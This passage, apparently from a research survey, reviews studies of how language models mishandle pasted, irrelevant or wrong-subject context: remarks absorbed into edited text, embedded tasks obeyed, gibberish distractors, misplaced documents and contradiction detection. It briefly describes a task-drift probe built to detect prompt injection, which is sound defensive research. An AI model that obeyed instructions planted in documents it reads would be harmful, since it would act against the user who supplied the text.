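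Models therefore seem to infer where pasted text ends partly from whether the next line fits with it. A sentence about oat milk stands out below a Python function, but a line that starts with a hash sign, as Python comments do, looks like part of the program. This agrees with the research on role confusion, which found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

The experiment can't show which kind of fit matters, because the suitable remarks differ from the casual ones in several ways. "# TODO: benchmark the serialization bottleneck in staging" is punctuated like code, uses a programmer's vocabulary and could well be about the program above it. Putting a hash sign in front of "I barely slept last night" would have tested the punctuation alone, but SEAM didn't include that condition.

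The suitable remarks did not always increase absorption either. On single sentences, Opus's rate fell from 84% to 50%. The remarks written for these texts include "the vending machine on the third floor has been broken for weeks now", without a capital letter or a full stop. This does not obviously suit a sentence about vaccines better than the remark about oat milk does, and the missing capital may have helped Opus recognise it as chat. The researchers judged which remarks suited the texts when they wrote the lists, and they did not measure suitability separately.

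Timing could also have affected the comparison. For most models, the researchers ran the artifact-native condition more than a month after the newline condition, and the model behind a given name may have changed in between. But they ran both conditions on the same day for each of the three frontier models, and those models showed the largest increases, so timing is unlikely to explain the result.

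It is less clear that absorbing a suitable remark is always a mistake. A program followed by a typed comment is identical, character for character, to a pasted program that already ended with that comment. No model can tell the two apart from the text alone. If p is the share of such messages in which the last line really belongs to the pasted text, the lowest error rate a model can achieve is

error = min(p, 1 − p)

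If nine in ten code comments at the end of such messages came with the paste (p = 0.9), the best policy is to keep them all and be wrong one time in ten. A model that followed this policy would absorb every code comment in SEAM and score 100%, the worst possible result. The oat milk remark is stronger evidence of a real failure, because a careful human editor would probably see that it didn't belong in a sentence about vaccines.

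SEAM also has no condition in which an odd last line belongs to the pasted text, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A model that always deleted the last line of a message would absorb nothing and get a perfect score, even though it would damage many ordinary edits. The best way to handle an ambiguous line might be to keep it and mention it to the user, but the instruction to return only the revised text discourages that.

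### Marking where the paste ends

Markers around the pasted text had a much larger effect than spacing. Absorption fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Opus, from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 29.3% to 3.0% for Gemini. The reduction was significant in 19 of the 20 models, all except Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed at just over 7%.

The text and the remark were the same in both conditions, so the markers must account for the difference. Adding the markers stopped GPT-5.6-sol from absorbing 61 remarks and did not cause it to absorb any new ones. Much of the original failure therefore came from missing information about where the text ended, which software can supply. But GPT-5.6-sol still absorbed more than one remark in ten with the boundary marked, so missing information was not the only cause.

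SEAM tested only one format, a marker at each end of the text containing a code unique to that example. It cites prompt injection work by Hines and colleagues (2024), who found that marking text throughout worked better than marking only its start and end. The same might hold for absorption.

Some models also told the user about the remark. With the markers in place, Opus left the remark out of the edited text and mentioned it separately in 17.7% of its replies, although the instruction had asked for only the revised text. The scorer correctly does not count this as absorption. When the researchers added a sentence ruling out notes and commentary, the share fell to 2.3%. Absorption did not rise. It was 1.3% before the change, excluding two false positives, and 0.7% after it. Opus could evidently leave the remark out without mentioning it, so the absence of a mention in other replies doesn't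 show that it had missed the boundary.

In the mitigation condition, the researchers kept the markers and told the model not to include anything from outside them. This removed all detected absorption in ten models, including the three frontier ones. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest remaining rate, at 12.0%.

However, the extra instruction made Opus more likely to break the code it edited. In one of the two code datasets, the researchers checked whether Opus's edited Python programs were still valid. With the instruction, 16 of the 50 were invalid, compared with none in the clean condition or with markers alone. In eight of the 16, Opus had copied the markers into the program, and removing those lines repaired it. The researchers do not explain the other eight. They ran this check only for Opus, and it covers only syntax, so a program that passed could still contain a bad edit. For a programmer,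 removing the last 2% of absorbed remarks would not be worth a 32% chance of broken code, although software could strip out the copied markers automatically.

### Paste marking in chat software

Few people would type markers around everything they paste, but a chat program can detect a paste and add them automatically. Panthi and colleagues report that the chat box in Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor now marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks, so that the model can tell it from typed text. They cite the changelog for Claude Code version 2.1.280, released on 22 September 2026.

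The threshold would leave 100 of SEAM's 300 texts unmarked, including all 50 single sentences. Absorption was most common with those sentences, at 86–98% for the four models with detailed results. This may matter little in a programming tool, where pasted code and error logs are often long, but in an email assistant it would leave out many of the short edits that most need a marker.

Paste marking also can't help when someone writes the whole message in another program and pastes it in. The text and the remark then arrive in a single paste, so the marking would label even the user's request as pasted text. Messages that are dictated, sent by an agent or sent through a developer's own software have no record of a paste.

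Other interfaces separate a comment from pasted text more visibly. Willison (2026), in *Pasted File Editor*, describes how Anthropic's claude.ai turns a large paste into a file attachment, which leaves only the typed words in the message box. Willison's own prototype does the same with pastes of 1,000 characters or more, so it too leaves shorter pastes mixed with the user's typing.

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to text from other agents. Since 18 September 2026, Claude Code has indented the results returned by a subagent (a helper that handles part of a job) under a header that identifies the source. Anthropic says this is meant to keep the text from passing as the session's own instructions. In October it also added a setting to the VS Code extension that stops text selected in the editor from being added to the user's messages, which removes one way for unintended text to get in.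 Panthi and colleagues tested none of these products, so their results don't show how much any of them reduces absorption.

### Pasted text that contains a task

The opposite error is for the model to treat pasted text as a request from the user. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants English maths problems translated into Chinese. The model may solve the problems instead.

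In a benchmark of 2,000 cases, the model had to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that itself contained a task. The embedded tasks were reasoning questions, requests for code, maths problems, questions designed to reveal social bias, and questions about a story. Unlike SEAM, the benchmark put the label "Instruction:" before the real request and "Input:" before the text, so the model could see where the text began. GPT-4o judged each output by answering two or three yes/no questions, such as whether it was in the right language and whether it still had all its multiple-choice options.

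None of the six models handled all the cases reliably. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, but it wrote the function instead. On average, the models did what the user wanted in 74% of cases with maths problems, 61% with requests for code and only 5% with questions about a story. With the story questions, GPT-4o succeeded in 7% of translations and none of the other edits.

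The lengths of the outputs support these very low scores. An edited story should be roughly as long as the original, which was often 700 tokens or more, but most outputs had fewer than 200 because the model had answered the question at the end instead of editing the story. A person who asked for a translation and got a one-line answer would notice at once, but someone processing thousands of texts automatically, as Hwang and colleagues had in mind, might not.

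All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably don't describe current assistants. The experiments with different prompts may be more informative, since they show what makes the error more or less likely. Longer texts made the error more likely. When the task was to translate a story with a question at the end, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31% for texts of about 360 tokens to 2% for texts of about 3,000. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the greater distance between the instruction and the question.

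They also told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question or instruction inside the text as part of the text and not to solve it. For translations of stories with questions, this raised the success rate from 0% to 13%. The main results give the starting figure as 9%, so the real gain may be smaller. On the other kinds of text, the gain was at most five percentage points.

Moving the real instruction below the text made the results worse for most kinds of text, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply followed whichever instruction came last. Llama's success rate at translating requests for code fell from 82% to 8%, and for maths problems it fell from 92% to 72%. People often write their messages in this order. Two annotators independently reviewed a sample of the real conversations that Panthi and colleagues had collected, and agreed that 89 messages combined an embedded text with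 a request. One annotator judged that the text came first in 68 of them, and the other in 62.

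## Unrelated text left in the prompt

Some material in the context is unrelated to the request. The analyst might leave a page of error messages above the request for a summary, or ask for the summary at the end of a long conversation about another client. The error messages don't contain a conflicting figure for company A's revenue, so a careful reader would skip them. Most models seem to do the same, judging by their average scores.

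### Steady averages, unsteady answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on questions with and without unrelated text. In the main experiment, the text was 10,000 tokens of gibberish, made of random strings such as "cfkywa" and "pufozu" and placed in a separate message before the question. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and two open-answer ones (Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA). Each model answered every question 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it, using ten different gibberish texts. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as the model allowed.

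Average accuracy usually changed little. For GPT-5.5, it moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. But an average can stay still while the answers beneath it change. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about company A, first with a clean prompt and then with the error messages left in:

| Question | Chance of a right answer, clean | With error messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
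| 1 to 8 (each) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 0 |

A tester who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the error messages were harmless, but they would be a problem for an analyst who needed the answer to question 9.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other measures. If Δᵢ is the change on question i and there are N questions, then

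instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

The formula ignores the sign of each change, so gains and losses can't cancel. In the example, instability is (50 + 50) / 10 = 10 points. The second measure is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Here that is question 9 alone, with a loss of 50 points.

The table gives the MMLU-Pro results for six of the models, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

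| Model | Accuracy without gibberish | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 comes closest to the invented example, with no change on average but a loss of almost 20 points on the worst tenth. In other cases the average did change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA.

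These figures exclude ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers estimated from the clean runs and subtracted. This roughly halved GPT-5.5's figures. The remaining effect was repeatable. When the researchers split each model's MMLU-Pro runs into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, because each Δᵢ is an average over ten gibberish texts, and a question that some texts helped and others harmed would look stable.

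One of the problems GPT-5.4 got wrong with gibberish in the context was 22 / 2 + 9. It first wrote 19 both with and without the gibberish. With the clean prompt, it then worked through the calculation and corrected its answer to 20, but with the gibberish it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. On another question, about which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 answered Z with the clean prompt, although Z isn't a vowel, and correctly answered E with the gibberish.

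In the arithmetic example, the model gave its answer before working through the problem, so it makes sense that reasoning first helped. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. A low reasoning setting also removed much of GPT-5.4's instability. Higher settings did not consistently reduce it further, and GPT-5.4 sometimes solved the wrong problem even at the high setting. Assistants that reason before they answer should be steadier than the table suggests, though unrelated text can still affect them.

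### Which questions change

Testers probably can't list the fragile questions in advance. The changes in one model's accuracy had almost no correlation with the changes in another's (0.00 on average for MMLU-Pro), and ambiguous wording did not predict them either. A model's own uncertainty modestly predicted how much its accuracy on a question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

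Gibberish makes a clean test but rarely ends up in a prompt by accident, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random real words, random web pages, and 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers. All three made its answers less stable. The earlier questions had the largest overall effect, perhaps because they looked most like the task. The analyst's long conversation about another client may therefore be riskier than the error messages. Length mattered too, but even ten tokens of gibberish had a measurable effect.

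The researchers graded only whether the final answer was right, so their results don't show how often a model mentioned the 10,000 tokens of nonsense before the question. A person would probably have asked about that text.

### How unrelated text weakens an answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside smaller open models. In one example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's score for "Berlin", measured before conversion to a probability, by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. Neither sentence suggests another capital, so the drop doesn't come from a conflict between two sources.

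The model copies words from the unrelated sentence. Its attention step is divided among many small components called heads, and some of them carry "Computers" to the position where the model predicts the next word. This copying would give "Berlin" more competition, but it would not explain why the score for "Berlin" itself falls.

The researchers therefore searched for heads that paid attention to the unrelated text and at the same time gave less support to the right answer. They called these *intrusion heads*. They split the output of each one into two parts:

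output = P + U

P is the contribution from the unrelated sentence, and U is the contribution from everything else, mainly the question. P made words like "Computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The drop in support for "Berlin" came from U, because the heads shifted some of their attention to the unrelated sentence and drew less support from the question.

To test whether these heads matter, the researchers chose about ten in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and blocked their view of the added context from the final position. If a head had been giving that context a share a of its attention, blocking it changes the output to

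output = U / (1 − a)

If a head had 20% of its attention there, the block removes P and increases the rest by a quarter. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, then used the same heads on four other tasks, covering maths problems with irrelevant details and questions with extra Wikipedia passages or medical abstracts. On average, the block recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distracting text. If the text had lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, the block would raise it to about 76%.

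Blocking 20 heads instead of 10 recovered only 31%, because the larger set included heads that the models also need for reading useful context. Replacing the model's internal state at the final position with the state from a run without the distraction recovered 98%. This method requires the clean prompt, so it can't help someone who has already pasted in the wrong text, but it shows that nearly all the damage could still be undone at that point in the model.

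These experiments give good evidence for part of the mechanism in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They don't explain why unrelated text helps on some questions, because the search counted only decreases in support for the right answer. The block also doesn't identify unrelated text. Someone has to specify which part of the prompt is context, and the block then keeps the heads from using any of it, including the useful parts.

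### Unrelated text beside an image

Unrelated text can also change a model's answers about an image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave four small open models yes/no questions about images, with and without a random passage from Wikipedia. Adding the passage changed between 2.3% and 20.5% of the answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. As with the gibberish, these changes did not always show up in the accuracy score. Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers on one benchmark while its accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

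How the prompt introduced the passage made a large difference. When it described the same kind of passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on that benchmark. Its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so almost every change was from "yes" to "no". The other models reacted less, and some hardly at all. Still, software that puts everything it retrieves under a heading like "relevant documents" could make a stray document more harmful.

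Wang and colleagues found a fairly simple pattern behind these changes. They measured a model's preference as

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

so that a positive m means "yes". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object is in the picture, adding a passage without the misleading introduction changed the preference to roughly

m(with text) ≈ 0.55 m − 1.05

The first number shrinks every preference and the second shifts it towards "no". A "yes" answer stays "yes" only if m was above 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, which means the model had given "yes" a probability of at least 87%. Weaker "yes" answers tend to become "no", and the researchers found that most changes occurred where the model had been nearly undecided.

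Their explanation for the shrinking resembles the account of intrusion heads. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so additional text leaves less for the image and the question. The steady push towards "no" does not match the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models did better on some questions and worse on others, with little overall direction. The two experiments used different models, tasks and answer formats, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

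### What a probe can read inside the model

If a model's internal activity showed that a passage was irrelevant, software could remove the passage or warn the user. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, looked for this signal with a *probe*, the kind of classifier that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. They divided long inputs into chunks, paired each chunk with the question, and trained the probe to recognise the chunks that helped to answer it. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe could recognise them by about the thirteenth layer, before the model produced any text. More than 90% of the time, the useful chunk was among the 30% that the probe scored highest.

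The probe did much worse on randomly initialised versions of the models, so the signal comes from what the models learned in training. Without the question, the probe found the useful chunk only 25–36% of the time, about as often as picking 30% of the chunks at random would, so it was detecting a match between chunk and question. A page of error messages, for example, isn't irrelevant in itself, since it might be exactly the right page for a programmer's question.

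A model's activity can contain this signal even when the model doesn't use it well. In one test, Llama 3 8B had to find an item by its description among others that matched most of the description. It answered correctly 7% of the time, although the probe, reading the model's activity, kept the right chunk 99% of the time. Removing the chunks that the probe scored low raised accuracy to 68%. Asking Llama whether each chunk contained the answer, and removing chunks based on its replies, raised accuracy to only 20%.

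That gap did not appear in every test. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B got 89–90% right after judging the chunks in words, but 78–79% with the probe. On two standard question-answering datasets, using the probe changed scores by anywhere from about −4 to +4 points. The probe examined each chunk separately, whereas an assistant normally reads everything together, so the signal might be less clear in ordinary use.

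In an earlier probe, *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's internal activity after it had read the user's request, and again after it had also read an outside document. A classifier used the difference to predict whether the document had introduced a new task, which the researchers call *task drift*. On six models, it scored above 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a document with an inserted instruction almost always got a higher drift score than one without.

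The researchers designed this classifier as a defence against prompt injection, but they point out that harmless instructions can cause drift too. It might therefore flag an old email containing an instruction to cut something to one page. It would probably not flag company B's spreadsheet or the error messages, since they contain no new task. The normal cases in its training were documents without inserted instructions, so it learned to pass ordinary text, whatever the subject.

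Neither probe makes the assistant flag anything, because the probe's score does not appear in the reply. A developer could connect the score to a warning on the screen, but would then have to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms. Keeping the best 30% of chunks, as Jin and colleagues did, would not be enough, because it would still keep 30% of company B's spreadsheet if that were the only attachment.

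### Leftovers from earlier in the conversation

Most unrelated text in a long conversation gets there without any mistake by the user, because earlier messages and replies normally stay in the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined real conversations and classified 36.4% of the later messages as answerable without any of the history. For those messages, the earlier text is unnecessary at best.

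Leftover text can also cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, then later asked to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply still in the context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Models can also carry over invented facts and habits of style, and the researchers call all such carryover *context pollution*.

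Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations and found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations (39.3%). In the most common form, GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply after the user had changed the request. Researchers confirmed only some of these cases by hand, so the rates are approximate.

They then replaced the earlier replies with the same amount of unrelated text, taken from Wikipedia or from random Python programs, and generated new answers. All 96 cases in the three main categories disappeared. The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the pollution, not the length of the context. This is plausible, but the test made any other result unlikely, because a false fact can't carry over from a deleted reply and the judge was looking for carryover rather than for wrong answers in general. The filler may have caused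 other errors, as gibberish did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

The filler led to one of the few cases in any of these experiments where a model flagged a problem unprompted. GPT-5.2 said that something had gone wrong with its earlier replies, that "they were unrelated garbage text", and apologised. It was wrong to think the replies were its own, since the researchers had written them into the conversation. They found this example while spot-checking, so it doesn't show how often models make such remarks.

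Deleting the whole history made the answers considerably worse overall, so it is not a good general remedy. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better, and the resulting answers were often preferred to those based on the full conversation. The analyst is moving to a different client, so starting a new conversation would be simpler than either.

### A film in a police report

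Unrelated material can also enter through a microphone. In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. According to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the software wrote in one draft that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station that it had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats the story, with FOX 13 as its source.

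The details are less certain than the headlines suggest. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council a similar story in late October, before Heber City's own trial began. Sever had heard it from a relative in the police department of West Jordan, another Utah city, and thought the film was something like *Harry Potter*. There may have been two such reports, or one that changed in the retelling. Heber City was testing two products, Code Four and Draft One, and FOX 13 does not say which wrote the draft.

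In both versions, the software treated a film's soundtrack as part of the events at the scene. This is more serious than a wrong answer to a quiz question because the unrelated material became the content of the report. Neither account mentions a warning in the draft. People noticed the error because the report described something impossible, an officer turning into a frog. If the television had been showing a crime drama, a threat or a mention of a gun could have gone into the report and looked normal.

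Both departments rely on officers to check the drafts. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors, which the officer must find and correct before continuing. The sheriff's office in nearby Summit County considered this setting essential but found that it reduced the time saved, and decided not to keep the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever told The Park Record that he hadn't known it existed. Draft One also doesn't keep its original drafts, so a department can't go back through them to see how often background noise got in.

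## A similar document about the wrong subject or year

If an assistant is asked about company A but given company B's spreadsheet, the mistake is harder to notice than a film soundtrack in a police report, because almost everything about the spreadsheet fits the request. It covers the right quarter, has the same layout as company A's and contains a row called "revenue". Only the company's name shows the mistake, and it may appear just once, in a header above hundreds of cells.

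Automatic retrieval makes such near matches common because it looks for documents that resemble the question, and last year's report or a competitor's may resemble it almost as closely as the right one. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that in filings to the US securities regulator, similar facts recur across reporting periods and comparable firms. A model can even give the correct figure from the wrong evidence.

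Relevance is also a poor guide here. A probe built to detect passages that match the question, like Jin and colleagues', might well give company B's figures a high score, because they match a question about company A's figures in nearly every respect.

### A true passage about the wrong township

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested how often a true statement about the wrong thing leads a model to a wrong answer. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions has a *scope*, meaning the particular entity, time and place it asks about. One question asks for the 2010 population of the Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio. Coshocton County, also in Ohio, has an Adams Township too. The researchers prepared three passages for the question:

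| Passage | County named | Population given | True? | About the right township? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clinton | 2,091 | yes | yes |
| Out-of-scope | Coshocton | 790 | yes | no |
| False | Clinton | 790 | no | yes |

The correct and out-of-scope passages are each 23 words long and differ in only three words, which give the county's name, its number of townships and its population.

The same pattern holds for every question. If s is the scope of the question, s′ is a scope that differs from it in one respect, and v gives the true value for any scope, the passages pair a scope with a value as follows:

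correct = (s, v(s))

out-of-scope = (s′, v(s′))

false = (s, v(s′))

The last two support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the *lure*. This lets them compare a misplaced document with an inaccurate one. The other options are the right answer, two more wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

In 400 of the questions, the passages concern state minimum wages on different dates or in different states. Another 367 cover general facts that vary with time or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a certain day, and 192 involve namesakes like the two townships. Two people independently checked each of 150 sample questions, and both approved 149. In the remaining question, it was unclear whether Jamie Elliott was the James Harry Elliott in the passages.

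The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To see what the passages changed, they looked mainly at questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage at all, which left between 388 and 512 questions per model. The table gives the average results. (The first row covers all 959 questions.)

| Passages supplied | Right answer | Lure | "Insufficient information" |
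|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Out-of-scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Correct and out-of-scope | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct and false | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |

The out-of-scope passage did much less harm than the false one, but it still made models switch from a right answer to the lure in almost 30% of cases. OLMo-2-13B did so 73% of the time, and the other five models ranged from 16% to 26%.

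Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the harm from the out-of-scope one. The two passages don't conflict because each describes a different township, so a model only has to use the one with the matching name. A false passage contradicts the correct one, and a model can't use the name to choose between them. In that case, the order of the passages made a large difference. Models chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. The first passage was also nearest to the question, so the researchers can't tell whether being first or being near gave it the advantage.

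### When the model has no answer of its own

The 29.3% average combines very different results. The first column of figures below, calculated from the published question counts, shows how often models answered correctly without any passage.

| Difference between the scopes | Right with no passage | Chose the lure with the out-of-scope passage |
|---|---|---|
| Place, general facts | 80% | 8% |
| Time, general facts | 49% | 28% |
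| Date, minimum wage | 44% | 36% |
| State, minimum wage | 39% | 31% |
| Namesake | 30% | 74% |

The wrong passage generally misled the models more often on topics they had learned less about. A random guess among the four substantive answers would be right 25% of the time, so many of the "known" answers about namesakes were probably lucky guesses. A model that had guessed 2,091 had little basis for choosing that number over a figure in a document.

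A check by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. From a sample of 200 questions, they kept only those a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, which removes many lucky guesses. The lure rate for out-of-scope passages fell from 27.7% to 17.6%, and to 9.5% without OLMo.

This is a problem for the analyst, because people often attach a document to supply information the model lacks, and company A's latest quarter is unlikely to be in the model's training data. Without another figure to compare with the $265 million, the model can detect the mistake only from the company name in the document.

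### Choosing "insufficient information"

If the only document is about the wrong company and the model knows nothing about the right one, the correct response is to say there isn't enough information. When given only the out-of-scope passage, models chose that option 12.2% of the time. This figure slightly understates how well they did, because the prompt allowed them to answer from memory and more than half of their answers were right.

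The researchers then told the models to use only evidence about the exact entity and time in the question, and to choose "Insufficient information" if that evidence was not enough. This made "Insufficient information" clearly the right choice. The models chose it 77.9% of the time, but still chose the lure 15.1% of the time. OLMo chose "Insufficient information" in only 29% of cases, while the other models ranged from 78% to 94%.

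The instruction also reduced accuracy when the passage was the correct one, from 98.7% to 91.3%. Models chose "Insufficient information" for only 0.8% of these questions, so needless caution explains little of the drop. Most of the new errors were other wrong answers, and most of the drop came from two of the Qwen3 models. An instruction to abstain made the image model that Ahmed and colleagues tested decline 38% of correct images. A short passage that names its subject may be much easier to check than a picture.

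In a separate test on 200 questions, the researchers asked the models directly whether each passage had the same scope as the question. Overall, the models recognised 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages. Gemma-3-12B recognised 194 of the 200, but Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 65. Every model accepted all 200 correct passages, so Gemma's score can't come from a tendency to expect problems, a possible explanation for the high scores in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

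Even when a model had judged a passage to be out of scope, it still chose the lure on an average of 20.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. OLMo raises this average too, and the other models' rates were between 7% and 19%. The judgments and answers came from separate requests, so the models may not have noticed the mismatch while answering.

MisleadQA may understate how well current assistants would do, because the models it tested are small, they had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. It may also overstate how well assistants would do with real documents, because each test passage makes a single claim and states its scope. In a real report, the year might be on the cover and the figure on page 60.

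### Statements from other years

*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026), a trade-press article, describes a study of longer documents by Seekr, an AI vendor. Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Each model first received only the correct statement, then the correct one alongside similar statements from other years. In a third condition, a retrieval system searched all the statements.

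| Documents supplied | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct statement and other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Retrieval from all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only the questions that the models answered. Most of that large drop came from retrieval selecting the wrong statement. The second row is more interesting here because the models did worse even though the right statement was there. Seekr says it traced each answer to its source, and it attributes the decline to models relying on a similar but wrong document.

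The drops in the second row amount to eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. If every changed answer was a loss, a result this one-sided in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight for Qwen and one in 128 for Llama. The article gives only the totals, so gains may have offset further losses, which would make chance a more likely explanation. Both models date from 2024, and the study's author, Ben Faircloth, leads AI strategy and research at Seekr. The result is plausible but needs a larger test.

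It also seems to conflict with MisleadQA, where adding the correct passage removed nearly all the harm. The documents' length and structure may explain the difference. A financial statement contains many figures, often with last year's beside this year's, so a model has to find the right column as well as the right document.

Those extra columns also mean that a report for a different year can still be the right source. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), a set of questions about banks' accounts, records the figure's year separately from the document's year, because a figure for 2022 may come from the 2023 annual report. An assistant that objected to every mismatch would raise many false alarms.

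A document can also cause errors by being newer than the period a question is about. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about company filings, gives an example of a question about fiscal year 2025. The retrieved evidence included later developments in export controls, and the system based its answer on these instead of the 2025 disclosure. The remedy was a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question, and to send the case for review if later events would change the answer.

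There is some evidence that commercial products also make this kind of error. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports an audit of six chatbots on questions about the news. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed 32.7% of them (about 490) to a source on a related topic that contained different facts. The chatbots almost always answered correctly when they found a correct source, which suggests that for short news questions, errors come more from choosing the wrong document than from confusing documents already in the context.

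### Asking a model to look for contradictions

Another possible safeguard is to have a model check the retrieved documents for contradictions. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested this in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* with 1,867 sets of documents. They left 700 sets unchanged and used Claude 3 Sonnet to add a contradiction to each of the others. They then asked four models whether the documents contained conflicting information, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

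The paper gives the detection rates, and the false-alarm rates below follow from its other figures.

| Model | Detected, direct | False alarms, direct | Detected, step by step | False alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30% | 5% | 57% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4% | 1% | 34% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 8% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.4% | 30% | 22% |

Most of the models rarely raised false alarms, but even the best result missed more than 40% of the contradictions. Thinking step by step helped both Claude models but made Llama 3.3 70B much worse, so it isn't a reliable fix. These models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

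The type of contradiction also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B found 89% of contradictions between two documents when asked directly, but no model found more than 46% of those within a single document. If newer models show the same pattern, a stray page would be harder to catch after someone had merged it into the right file than while it was a separate attachment.

Some of the missed contradictions may not have been real. In one type, a third document makes the first two incompatible, and human annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 such sets.

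Even a perfect contradiction detector could miss a document about the wrong subject, because figures for different subjects don't contradict each other. Company A's revenue of $410 million is consistent with company B's revenue of $265 million, and the populations of the two townships are also consistent with each other. If company B's spreadsheet is the only attachment, the detector can compare it only with the request, and this test included no request.

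### Mixed-up patients

In medicine, the equivalent of company B's spreadsheet is another patient's note. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) quotes a hospital incident report about such a case, which didn't involve AI. About a day after a woman was admitted, a nurse found another patient's electronic record attached to the woman's file and discovered that the drugs on the woman's medication chart weren't ones she usually took.

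Searches found no controlled test in which an assistant doing ordinary work receives a patient's record containing another patient's note. In the closest experiment, six open models audited runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy. In 60 of the copies, the agent looked up or wrote to the wrong patient's record.

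When the models saw the full run and were told to check each step, they flagged 98% of the wrong-patient copies on average. They also flagged about 6% of the correct runs. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs. They also couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, which were half of the wrong-patient errors.

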